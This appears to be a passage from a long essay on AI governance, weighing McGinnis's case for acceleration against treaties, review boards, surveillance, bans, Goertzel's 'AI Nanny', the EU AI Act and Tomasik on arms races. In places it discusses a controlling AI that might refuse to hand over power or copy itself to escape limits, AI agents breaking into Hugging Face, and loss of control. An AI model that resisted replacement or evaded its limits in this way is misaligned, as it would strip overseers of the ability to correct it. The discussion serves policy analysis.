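Tomasik also lists successful bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. The chemical ban is the best answer to McGinnis's claim about international institutions. Under a convention in force since 1997, inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants as well as weapons sites, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile members had declared, including America's and Russia's. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, so the system doesn't catch every violation. Armies also had less to lose by giving these weapons up, because masks and protective suits reduce their effect and the great powers kept their nuclear weapons.

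The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme counts against McGinnis's claim that restraint empowers the worst states. The United States had given up such weapons, but the Soviet programme hardly changed the balance of power because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Whether restraint in AI would be as harmless depends on whether a lead in AI can overcome nuclear deterrence.

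Blinding lasers are the most interesting case for AI because governments banned them in 1995, before any army had used them widely. This contrasts with the claim in a Hoover Institution essay that regulation of a military technology has rarely, if ever, succeeded while countries were still learning its costs and benefits. The essay gives the aeroplane and the submarine as examples. But the laser ban only covers the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. It doesn't forbid developing them, and armies may still use lasers for aiming and measuring distance. A similar rule for AI might forbid certain weapons but wouldn't slow the research that could lead to an intelligence explosion.

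All three bans cover weapons that armies could do without. If McGinnis is right that AI is central to military power, none of the bans is a close precedent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2022), a Washington think tank, calls arms control "the exception rather than the rule", though it also counts unspoken mutual restraint as a success.

### Would the safe AI come first?

McGinnis wanted the government to fund *friendly* AI, a term he took from Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He thought officials knew too little to write rules for such a project or to offer a prize for finishing it. He proposed that they instead copy the National Institutes of Health and have panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists choose which projects to fund. The projects would have to both advance AI and include safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked.

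McGinnis hoped friendly AI would then help prevent the dangers of other kinds of AI, provided it could "maintain a head start in calculating power". He acknowledged that success wasn't guaranteed, but he said little about what would happen if safety took extra time.

Suppose that an American project that ignores safety would take ten years, and a similar Chinese project would take twelve. If safety work adds 30 percent to the American project's time, it takes thirteen years and finishes second. It can add at most 20 percent without falling behind. Now suppose that grants cut the time by 15 percent, so that the safe project takes about eleven years and wins. If the grant holders publish their work, as scientists usually do, the Chinese project may also speed up by 15 percent, finish in about ten years, and win.

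Grants work better if they reduce the time that safety adds to a project. If they cut it from 30 to 10 percent, the safe project takes eleven years and finishes a year before the Chinese one. Publishing safety methods does no harm in this case, because they don't help a project that ignores safety, and its developers may decide to adopt them. So McGinnis's panels should have favoured research on safeguards over research that also made AI more capable.

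Careless projects at home are a bigger problem for his plan. In this example, the American project that ignores safety is the fastest, and it beats the safe project even when safety adds only 10 percent. McGinnis opposed the regulation that could stop it. A small grant programme would have to move faster than private companies, which in 2026 spend far more than any grant programme he had in mind.

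His assumption that advanced AI could be built in a garage makes this worse. If a few people with little money can build it, a ban is very hard to enforce, but a friendly project would also struggle to stay ahead of its many rivals. If it takes enormous resources, a well-funded friendly project might keep its lead, but inspectors would also have something to inspect, which would weaken his case against a treaty.

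### From rogue states to China

By 2017 McGinnis was worried mainly about China. The entrepreneur Elon Musk had asked America's state governors to regulate AI, and McGinnis replied in Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that having the government direct and restrict AI was "much the same thing" as slowing it down, and that either would let other countries get ahead. He argued that China's size gave it more data and that its universities concentrated more on science. He wanted the United States to offer green cards to people with doctorates and to foreign students admitted to doctoral programmes in computer science, and repeated his call for grants for friendly AI.

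A safety rule gives up a country's lead only if it delays development by more than the length of the lead. If the United States is twelve months ahead and a rule delays it by three months, it is still nine months ahead. Treating all regulation as a slowdown ignores how long the delay is.

By August 2025, McGinnis had stopped proposing grants for friendly AI. In *America's Bet on AI*, McGinnis (2025) praised three executive orders by President Trump that eased environmental rules for data centres, promoted exports of American AI to allies and told federal agencies not to buy ideologically biased models. He argued that investors would supply enough money if regulators did not interfere, and that faster growth from AI was the only plausible solution to America's national debt. He also warned that China could replace the United States as the global superpower if it mastered AI first. In 2010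 he had proposed the grants to address the danger of losing control of AI, and his 2025 argument includes no other way to make the winner's AI safe.

The argument also depends on a US victory being better than a rival's. In 2010 McGinnis thought that the United States and other advanced industrial nations were likely to take more care with AI than other countries. In 2017 he added that researchers in less free societies face less criticism for building dangerous systems. A dispute in 2026 tested this assumption. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which could have cut it off from major business partners. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, an essay from March 2026, argues that the reason to want America to win the race is that free societies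 need to be able to defend themselves. That reason is weaker when the government punishes a company for refusing to help with mass surveillance.

But Anthropic could sue, as Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* (2026) reports, and a Chinese company would have had little hope of winning such a case. This gives some support to McGinnis's point about free societies. Reason, a libertarian magazine, sided with Anthropic on surveillance but still rejected Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on new data centres because it would give America's rivals "a dangerous advantage".

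Free courts and a critical press can restrain a government that misuses obedient AI, but they are less effective against AI that nobody controls. In testimony to Congress, Beall (2025) distinguished a race with China for economic and military advantage from a race of humanity "against time and our own creation". McGinnis's case for acceleration applies to the race with China, but an American victory in that race would help no one if building superhuman AI quickly is likely to end in a loss of control.

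### Would a lead change the balance of power?

The expert papers that Perry World House and RAND published in September 2025 discuss several of McGinnis's premises. The political scientist James Fearon questions how much power a lead in AI would bring. He argues that AGI won't let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. No one can test such an operation realistically, and the rival can use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect its systems from outside networks. So even a country with a huge lead in AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

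If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country that develops AGI slowly risks losing wealth and influence but not its independence, and McGinnis's warning about restraint is much weaker. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons. But governments act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that a state may attack because it expects a rival to gain a decisive weapon, even if the weapon would never work.

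Sarah Kreps comes closest to McGinnis's enthusiasm for speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got, and that a faster, more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage replies that speed is the danger, because companies already neglect safety to keep up with competitors. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but governments that believe they are in a close race have strong reasons to hide their progress.

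Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose ideas Daley applied to inspections, accept most of McGinnis's case against a conventional treaty. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. They still propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example with special hardware or digital watermarks that others could check. Companies that joined could charge governments more and keep access to valuable markets.

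The cartel needs far fewer members than the universal agreement McGinnis had in mind, and it gives companies a commercial reason to comply. But it would do little about an accidental intelligence explosion, since a civilian laboratory could cause one with a system not labeled as military.

### Détente or a race in 2026

Ferguson accepts that the United States and China are in a race but draws the opposite conclusion from McGinnis. He thinks the American lead is dangerous because China may fear a devastating cyberattack and act before one comes. China might try to take control of Taiwan and its chip factories, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties there rather than by invading. He therefore wants the two countries to agree on arms control for AI and to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers did with the bomb in the 1960s. He also wants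 AI companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

Ferguson admits that the Soviet Union wasn't ready to negotiate nuclear limits until it had caught up. He expects China to behave differently because being behind in AI leaves it exposed. This is possible, but China has long refused to join nuclear arms talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than America's. It may likewise see a freeze on AI as a way to keep it in second place. Ferguson also doesn't explain how either country would check the other's compliance, which was central to McGinnis's objection. If others can match Mythos within eighteen months, the two governments would have very little time to reach an agreement.

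The American government has so far followed McGinnis's reasoning. Its *AI Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance" that the nation will win. In May 2026, as Ferguson recounts, Trump postponed an order to set up voluntary reviews of advanced models before release. He told reporters that the country was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

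In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. A year earlier, McGinnis had quoted Amodei in support of an American-led coalition that would outcompete its adversaries. According to The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies backed slowing down. Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and called the risk from AI a "HOAX". His supporters settled on beating China as their main argument.

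Trump had said in May that the United States was already ahead. To reject even a short delay for safety, he would have to show that the lead is too small to allow one, or that the danger isn't real.

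## Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of regulation, surveillance and bans (2013)

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals from more than 300 works. A first version came out in July 2013, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The survey covers McGinnis's proposal that the government fund friendly AI instead of signing a treaty, as well as other writers' proposals for review boards, worldwide surveillance, outright bans and an AI that would police the planet.

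Alongside technical designs for safe machines, they found five groups of proposals for what society should do.

| Response | Typical proposal | Judgement in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Wait, because AGI is remote or harmless | Ignoring the risk takes more confidence than anyone should have |
| Integrate AGI into society | Give AGIs property rights and laws worth obeying | Works only if AGI develops slowly and people can already build safe AGIs |
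| Regulate research | Review, supervise or restrict dangerous projects | Worth supporting, but the best method is unclear |
| Merge with machines | Copy human minds into computers or connect brains to them | Might gain time, but isn't enough |
| Relinquish the technology | Ban AGI or restrict the chips it needs | Not viable |

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought people often forget that making some AGIs safe isn't enough. A proposal has to make nearly all of them safe, or stop the others from doing serious harm. One careful laboratory can't do that alone, so proposals that need states or laboratories to act together are very important.

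### Review boards

In 2012, Yampolskiy and the researcher Joshua Fox proposed boards like those that oversee medical and social research at universities. A board would decide whether a project could lead to AGI. It could then supervise the project, limit its funding or ban some or all of the work, while encouraging safety research.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal by the American judge Richard Posner, in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, for a law requiring scientists in dangerous fields to submit their projects to a federal board. The board would forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. AI was not Posner's most urgent concern, and he thought dedicated work on the danger from AGI could wait while people gathered more information.

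A national board can't stop research abroad. In 2005 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard called for international regulation to ensure that AGIs value people's long-term well-being, but he gave few details. The lawyer Grant Wilson made a much more detailed proposal for a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern". If it had, every member state would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit the research. The treaty would also set up ethical oversight for researchers, monitoring for misuse and oversight of scientific publications.

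One advantage of Wilson's plan over a fixed ban is that governments could sign it before they agree on how dangerous AI is. But they would then argue over who sits on the expert body, since a government ahead in AI would want experts who are sceptical of the danger, and one that is behind might want experts who are alarmed by it.

Hibbard's own work shows why a regulator should be slow to write a particular design into law. In 2001 he proposed training AGIs to recognize human happiness and value it. He withdrew the idea in 2012 because such an AGI could best achieve its goal by altering people to be as happy as possible, even against their will. A treaty that adopted his design in 2005 would have required every country to use a flawed design.

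A board must also be able to recognize dangerous research. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt pointed out that nobody has found a clear line between ordinary AI and AGI. If a board reviewed 1,000 projects, 10 of them dangerous, and stopped 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 5 percent of the harmless ones, it would stop 9 dangerous projects and about 50 harmless ones. Around 85 percent of the projects it stopped would be harmless. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that regulation may fail if researchers regard it as a nuisance and follow only the letter of the rules, and a board with this record would give them good reason to do both.

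One dangerous project also gets through, which may be enough to cause a disaster if Yudkowsky was right about the first-mover effect.

### Hughes on licences and computer networks

The sociologist and bioethicist James Hughes wanted governments to regulate AGI much as they had regulated earlier technologies, through national agencies and international cooperation. He explained parts of this plan to a conference in San Francisco in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes 2007).

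Hughes worried about software that evolves or escapes on the internet, as well as AI that somebody designs. In the news that week was the Storm Worm, a malicious program that had infected up to two million computers and attacked researchers who tried to examine it. Hughes wanted governments and security firms to extend the networks that detect computer viruses so that they could also detect and counter machine intelligence acting on its own. He thought the defenders would probably need powerful AI too, and questioned how well they could control it, comparing the problem to a soldier controlling an elephant on a battlefield.

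The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 resembled the danger Hughes described, except that a company was running them in a test. A network of detectors might pick up such an attack, but it would not reveal a powerful AI that a government kept disconnected from the internet.

Hughes also pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which about 40 countries coordinate controls on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, including supercomputers and some software. It shows that governments can agree on lists of dangerous computer technology. But each member decides for itself which exports to allow, China isn't a member, and export controls don't limit what a country builds for its own use. Such an agreement could therefore slow the spread of AI to outsiders without slowing a race between its members.

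Within countries, Hughes wanted the rules to depend on how dangerous a system was. People might need a licence to run an AI as dangerous as a car, just as they need one to drive. Perhaps only governments should own AI above a certain level, as should be the case with nuclear weapons, and some kinds might have to be illegal for everyone. Government ownership would take companies out of the race but leave the states, whose rivalry worried Shulman and Armstrong most.

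### Funding safe designs first

Like McGinnis, Shane Legg preferred grants to prohibitions. In 2009, a year before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, he proposed an organization that would fund safe AGI the way venture capitalists fund start-ups. It would support promising teams and cut off those that failed to make significant progress. A funder can easily see when a system becomes more capable, but may not be able to tell when it becomes safer. Without a separate test of safety, Legg's organization would therefore have rewarded the fastest teams.

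Bostrom had already named the general strategy *differential technological progress*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Muehlhauser and Salamon applied it to AI research, where they wanted safety work to advance faster than capability work. Governments could pursue this goal with grants, review boards or both.

Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that anyone knows which technologies to slow. Better computer networks might give a dangerous AGI more machines to break into, or might be harder to attack. Building AGI early might be reckless because nobody has solved the safety problems, or prudent because progress would be gradual while computers are still slow. These doubts are a good reason not to let officials rank whole industries by risk. They are a weaker reason not to fund work that mainly improves safety, such as ways to test whether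 an AI is deceiving its developers.

Goertzel and Pitt wanted developers to publish their code instead of submitting to regulation, while Hibbard supported both open code and regulation. Publishing lets outsiders find faults that the developers missed, but Hibbard's combination is hard to maintain because a regulator can't take back a program once anyone can copy it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy agreed with the writers who saw funding safe AGI as the primary solution. But unless safe designs are as cheap and capable as dangerous ones, funding has the same weakness as McGinnis's grants, because somebody still has to stop developers who ignore safety.

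### Watching researchers everywhere

Since a single country's refusal could defeat a global rule, several writers proposed international surveillance. Shulman hoped that early AI would make a treaty easier to verify, and suggested using it to search intercepted messages or even to serve as an inspector. If a machine inspector could report only violations, a country could give it access to every secret without exposing anything else.

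This would remove one of the main reasons governments refuse inspections, but both sides would have to trust the same machine. The inspected country would fear that the machine contained hidden instructions to leak secrets, while its rival would fear that the inspected country had tampered with it so that it never found anything. The two countries could write the software together and check each other's work, but they would also have to ensure that nobody altered the computers afterwards.

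The philosopher Mark Walker argued that people would sabotage a surveillance system that violated their privacy too much. He proposed cameras that automatically removed people from the picture but kept suspicious objects such as bombs. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this couldn't work, because researchers had repeatedly identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data. It would work even less well for AI, since a dangerous program has no distinctive shape for a camera to recognize.

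Sotala and Yampolskiy considered large-scale surveillance ethically problematic and thought that the danger from AGI alone would not persuade the public to accept it. They thought governments might nevertheless build surveillance systems for other reasons and later use them to look for AGI projects. The American and British governments were already building such systems. A month before the 2013 report, Edward Snowden had begun to reveal how much of the world's communications they were collecting. The public reaction showed how strongly people could resist surveillance even when its stated purpose was to stop terrorists.

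In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that a global regulator would be unwise and probably wouldn't work, because many countries would never give up AI while their adversaries were developing it. He also saw worldwide surveillance as a danger in itself. He preferred constant communication between governments, developers and professional bodies, together with agreements against particular malicious uses.

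Thierer is right that a system able to find any small group of programmers could also find any group of dissidents, but AI control may not require such a system. Sotala and Yampolskiy observed that the most advanced research usually takes large investments, which governments might detect by less intrusive means. Checking a country's biggest data centres doesn't require cameras in homes. If better methods eventually let people build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, governments will face the choice that Thierer describes. His alternative, communication, helps when countries misunderstand each other but does little about a country deliberately hiding a project.

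### Outlawing AGI

Proposals to ban thinking machines are older than computers. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler called for "war to the death" against machines before they could surpass people. In 2009 the robotics researcher Yueh-Hsuan Weng and his colleagues considered banning AGI, either permanently or until society had worked out how to reconcile human and robot values.

The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who wrote mainly about genetic engineering, cited precedents for giving up technologies. China gave up ocean voyages in the 1400s, and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s. More recently, Western countries abandoned the pesticide DDT and the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that China now has a navy, Japan fought in the Second World War, and DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably doesn't. Hughes had argued that a ban merely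 moves a technology to other countries. Hughes also rejected Joy's use of biological weapons as a precedent for relinquishment, because no country gave up vaccines or other peaceful biology.

Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that bans aren't viable because nobody has ever permanently given up a general technology with so many uses. But a ban may not have to be permanent. Japan kept guns scarce for about two centuries, and a delay half as long would give safety researchers far more time than they expect to have. The better objection is that countries that watch each other constantly would find a ban much harder to keep than Japan did. Japan had closed itself off and faced no serious foreign threat in that period, and it began to rearm when American warships arrived in 1853.

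Shulman had hoped that the size of the danger would bring governments together. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that AI might instead drive them apart. The physicist Mark Gubrud had argued in 1997 that automation would make countries more self-reliant and give them less reason to cooperate. So far, advanced AI has made countries more dependent on each other, because its chips come from a supply chain that no country controls alone. Miller feared that a country losing the race might launch a nuclear attack to stop a rival from finishing first, even if it expected to lose most of its own people.

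### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel thought that people could neither halt technology nor control it well enough, and that nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably respect human values. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed a more limited machine to protect humanity while people worked on that harder problem. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) presented the machine as one way Chalmers's intelligence explosion might fail to happen, since humanity might deliberately build it to delay the explosion or prevent it forever.

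The Nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems around the world and control a huge number of robots, as well as robot factories and self-driving cars. Goertzel wanted its makers to give it these goals and restrictions:

- It should strongly resist changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence.
- It should prevent technologies that threaten its ability to do its job.
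- It should help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods.
- It should avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- It should listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals.
- It should hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel disliked the idea of a machine in charge, as he disliked bosses and bureaucracies. But he thought people needed governments to protect them from armed gangs, and that they would come to need a Nanny for similar reasons. As technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill, while human officials become less able to track them. He called the 200 years somewhat arbitrary.

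The Nanny has one clear advantage over a treaty, since governments would have to agree to it only once. A treaty has to survive every change of government and every crisis. If it has a 99 percent chance of surviving each year, its chance of lasting 200 years is only 13 percent. But the Nanny would have to be reliable for just as long. Even if it had a 0.1 percent chance of going badly wrong each year, the chance of a failure within 200 years would be 18 percent, and nobody would be strong enough to correct it.

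Muehlhauser and Salamon raised the main objection, that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* summarizes their argument.

A programmer who could specify the Nanny's goals without loopholes would already know most of what a Friendly AI requires. To avoid actions that most people would oppose, the Nanny has to predict what billions of people would think if they were well informed. It also has to understand that it may not manipulate them into agreeing. To end involuntary death without locking everyone in a safe room, it has to know what else people care about. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that an AI with a built-in dislike of rapid self-improvement might simply make a copy that didn't share it.

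Goertzel replied to a similar objection that a Friendly AI has to keep its goals while repeatedly redesigning itself, which raises very difficult philosophical and technical problems. The Nanny avoids these because it stays roughly as intelligent as it was at the start. It is therefore better described as requiring a solution to most of the problems of Friendly AI than to all of them. Its makers would still have to specify its goals, which Goertzel called a tough problem without a perfect solution. He relied on the Nanny being willing to hear that it had misunderstood, but he admitted that it might also misunderstand the instruction to listen.

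The handover could also fail because the Nanny's goals conflict. It is supposed to accept a more intelligent AI as its successor, but also to prevent technologies that could stop it from doing its job, and a more intelligent AI would be one of them. The Nanny could also benefit from keeping control. If it cares about preventing disease and doubts that its successor would do this as effectively, it has a reason to stay in charge. Goertzel dismissed Omohundro's argument that an AI would seek power for its own purposes, because he thought it applied only to AIs competing with others of similar strength, but the Nanny would have this reason even without a rival.

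Goertzel expected programmers to give the first AGIs explicit goals, as in his own OpenCog project. He conceded that a Nanny might be much harder to make from a system that its designers understood poorly, such as a close imitation of the brain. That concession also applies to the AI that companies build today, because developers understand only part of what happens inside trained models.

Even a safe Nanny would need someone to put it in charge. Goertzel thought one group could install it without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they do now. If one group acts alone, its rivals have the same reasons to race or attack as in any other winner-take-all race. If governments cooperate, they must trust each other enough to give one machine control of their surveillance and robots, which is more trust than most treaties require. The Nanny would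 be most useful to governments that sincerely want to stop AGI but can't police an agreement themselves.

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the AI Nanny had promise but weren't sure anyone could make it work. They doubted that its goals would be easier to define than those of an AI without such limits. They also cited Goertzel and Pitt's worry that an AI that rapidly improves itself may be easier to build than one whose self-improvement is limited. In that case, a less careful project would probably beat the Nanny project.

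### The European Union's powers since August 2026

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation of AGI was unlikely in the near future, because most academics didn't take the danger seriously. They expected governments to regulate particular uses of AI, such as high-speed trading, but thought these rules probably wouldn't extend to basic AGI research.

The European Union's AI Act has gone further than Sotala and Yampolskiy expected. It sets rules for general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful, which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require changes and have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can also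 fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with revenue of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of €1.5 billion. If it expected to earn more than that by breaking the rules, it might break them and pay the fine. The power to remove a model from sale is harder to ignore, because the company would lose customers for as long as the order lasted.

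The Act also has a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, much like the experts in Wilson's treaty. But Wilson's experts could trigger a temporary ban on research in every member state. The Commission mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and the Act exempts models developed only for scientific research. Posner's board would have stopped a dangerous project before it began.

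Goertzel and Pitt had predicted that governments would act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone. They feared that full AGI might then arrive before countries could negotiate a treaty. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had some of this effect. Even the EU, whose members already shared a parliament and a court, took until 2023 to settle its detailed rules for general-purpose models, and the power to enforce them came three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release.

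The Act's rules apply to American and Chinese companies that sell their models in Europe, but not to the American and Chinese governments. The Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even by EU member states, and the Commission has no authority to inspect a laboratory run by the American or Chinese armed forces.

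## Tomasik on international cooperation and talking about the race (2013)

In December 2013 the essayist Brian Tomasik posted *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* on LessWrong. He argued that governments would probably take over AGI development, that hostility between them would make them careless and aggressive with it, and that ordinary work for peace might therefore make AI less dangerous. He also asked whether anyone should discuss an AI race in public, because hearing about one might lead governments to start it. If governments did run the leading laboratories, a law that exempted military AI would miss the greatest danger.

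Tomasik revised the essay until February 2016 for the website of the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. He kept the main argument. His additions include a quotation from Sam Altman and an objection to Bostrom's account, in his 2014 book, of what happens when rival teams keep secrets from each other.

### Why governments might take over

Tomasik reasoned that AGI would threaten national security, so powerful militaries wouldn't leave it in private hands unless they were very naive. In 2013 he expected the US military to eventually confiscate the work from "Google or Goldman Sachs", if the military wasn't secretly ahead already. He later changed the example to Google or Facebook. In the revised essay he admitted that the American government was generally slow and incompetent with computers, but he thought the Manhattan Project, the space race and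 the early internet showed what it could do when it tried hard. He also quoted a 2015 blog post by Altman, who co-founded OpenAI later that year, predicting that governments would probably "out-resource any private company" once they took superhuman AI seriously.

Tomasik named three ways in which private developers might avoid a takeover:

- An intelligence explosion might happen before anyone realized it was coming.
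- Developers might stay hidden for long enough, though better government surveillance would make this harder.
- Developers might move to a country where nobody could seize their work, though he thought other countries would try to prevent this, much as they try to suppress terrorism abroad.

A commenter on LessWrong suggested a fourth, that governments might fail to notice. The commenter thought most governments were still getting used to the internet and probably had no official assigned to watch for dangerous AI. Other commenters doubted that governments could build AGI at all. One joked that governments had trouble with ordinary websites, two months after the American health insurance site failed at launch. Another expected most top engineers to prefer $150,000 at Google to $200,000 from the government. Defenders of Tomasik's prediction pointed to the military's part in inventing the internet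 and the National Security Agency's skill in cryptography.

Tomasik answered that a government could forbid companies to compete with it, just as it prevents the private sale of advanced weapons. But a domestic ban would not stop a foreign rival. If a government project would take twelve years and a company would take eight, a government that shuts the company down gives its rival four extra years. A government that fears a race therefore has a reason to leave the work to whoever can do it fastest.

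### What governments have done so far

Private companies still led AI development in late 2026, although none of Tomasik's three exceptions had occurred. There had been no overnight explosion, and the leading companies had neither hidden nor fled abroad. The commenter's point about inattention fits the years before ChatGPT better than the years since. American officials now know what the companies are trying to build and are counting on them to beat China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

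Altman's prediction about resources has also failed so far. The investment Ferguson expects from four American companies works out at $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year, while the entire American defence budget is around $1 trillion.

The closest official proposal to what Tomasik expected came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. But it wanted the government to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and priority for supplies, rather than confiscating their work. Tomasik had allowed for this by writing that governments would control AI development "or at least partner closely with Google". That weaker prediction has been more accurate, though it was also much easier to get right.

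Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued a month later that the usual reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a state about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. Katzke and Futerman also warned that a race would make people more likely to lose control of the AI and would undermine liberal democracy. Their argument is strong against a government that expects total victory but weaker against one that expects AGI to bring wealth and a moderate military advantage, because its rivals then have less reason to start a war.

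The American government has mainly tried to slow China down. It has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. On 16 November 2026 it also restricted remote access to some of these chips, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. This was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in other countries. A government can thus take part in a race without running its own laboratory, which Tomasik didn't consider.

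The restrictions have slowed some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. But the head of Nvidia told Congress in December that he believed smugglers were getting computers containing the company's chips into China. Chinese companies are also replacing American chips. Alibaba is training its next main model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. If China builds a complete supply chain, the United States will lose some of its power to slow Chinese AI, and inspectors under a future treaty will find it harder to track new chips by monitoring a few known factories.

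### How hostility makes AI more dangerous

Tomasik thought governments could go wrong with AGI because they didn't understand its risks or because they wanted to use it for totalitarian purposes. He expected conflict to make both more likely, because hostile governments are more inclined to use AI as a weapon and more willing to neglect safety to win. He based the point about safety on a model that Armstrong and colleagues had published two months earlier.

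Tomasik also worried about whose values an AGI would serve. Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to follow the informed wishes of all humanity, but Tomasik doubted that Americans in a new cold war would agree to include the Chinese. A commenter replied that Americans and Chinese people might want much the same things if they knew more and thought more clearly. Tomasik accepted this and added it to the post, but he thought a cruder method, such as a vote, was much more likely, in which case it would matter a great deal who took part.

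Another commenter thought the problem had a simple solution, because an AI that kills everyone is as bad for its makers as for anyone else, so every government has a reason never to build one. Tomasik replied with an example in which a country values its own victory at 4, a rival's victory at 2 and everyone's death at 0. Such a country doesn't want to build a deadly AI, but it will accept some risk of doing so to improve its chance of winning.

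Tomasik's numbers imply a limit on how much risk of disaster a country would accept for a better chance of winning. Suppose a careful country has an even chance of winning and no risk of disaster, while haste raises its chance of winning to 90 percent if everyone survives. Being careful is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3. Haste is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8, multiplied by the chance that everyone survives. Haste is therefore the better choice if the risk of disaster is below about 21 percent. The table repeats the calculation for countries that feel differently about their rival.

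| Value of a rival's victory | Greatest risk of disaster worth taking |
|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 44% |
| 2 (Tomasik's example) | 21% |
| 3.5 | 5% |
| 4 (as good as winning) | 0% |

Tomasik wanted to weaken nationalism. If neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, he wrote, there would be no point in having the race.

The calculation assumes that a rival's AI would be as safe as one's own careful AI. A government that thinks its rival is reckless has a reason to race even if it cares about everyone equally. Miller posted several fictional scenarios under the essay. In one, an American president believes that China's AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity. He expects his own AI to be much safer if his team has another decade to work on it. He orders a nuclear attack that will kill over a billion people, and justifies it by the trillions who might live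 if humanity survives. Reliable information about the Chinese project might have prevented this war, though goodwill wouldn't have.

Miller was pessimistic about getting that information. In another scenario, the president considers letting each country monitor the other's AI programme, but concludes that both would set up a fake one for the inspectors to watch. The real Chinese programme has only twenty software engineers. Tomasik agreed this was a serious problem. He mentioned lie detectors, an idea he credited to Shulman, but wasn't sure governments would accept them "even when the future of the galaxy is at stake".

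### Peace as a way to make AI safer

Most of Tomasik's proposals would be worth considering even if AGI were impossible. They include a stronger United Nations, better treaties against the spread of weapons, research on how arms races start, and more trade and democracy. In the long run he hoped for some form of world government, since a single government with a monopoly on military development would have nobody to race against. He also recognized the need for methods that work with today's countries.

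Many people already work for peace, so Tomasik didn't expect to find easy opportunities for donors that everyone else had missed. He thought work against the spread of nuclear weapons was underfunded even compared with charities that fight poverty. But he suspected that a donation to technical research like MIRI's would do more good, and recommended international cooperation mainly to donors who didn't want to fund MIRI.

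Tomasik gave no estimate of the benefits, understandably, since they would be very hard to measure. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that governments will control AGI, and that hostility between them would add 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A campaign that removed a thousandth of that hostility would lower the overall risk by 1 in 20,000. This would be a remarkable achievement for a charity, but nobody knows how to detect such a small change in hostility.

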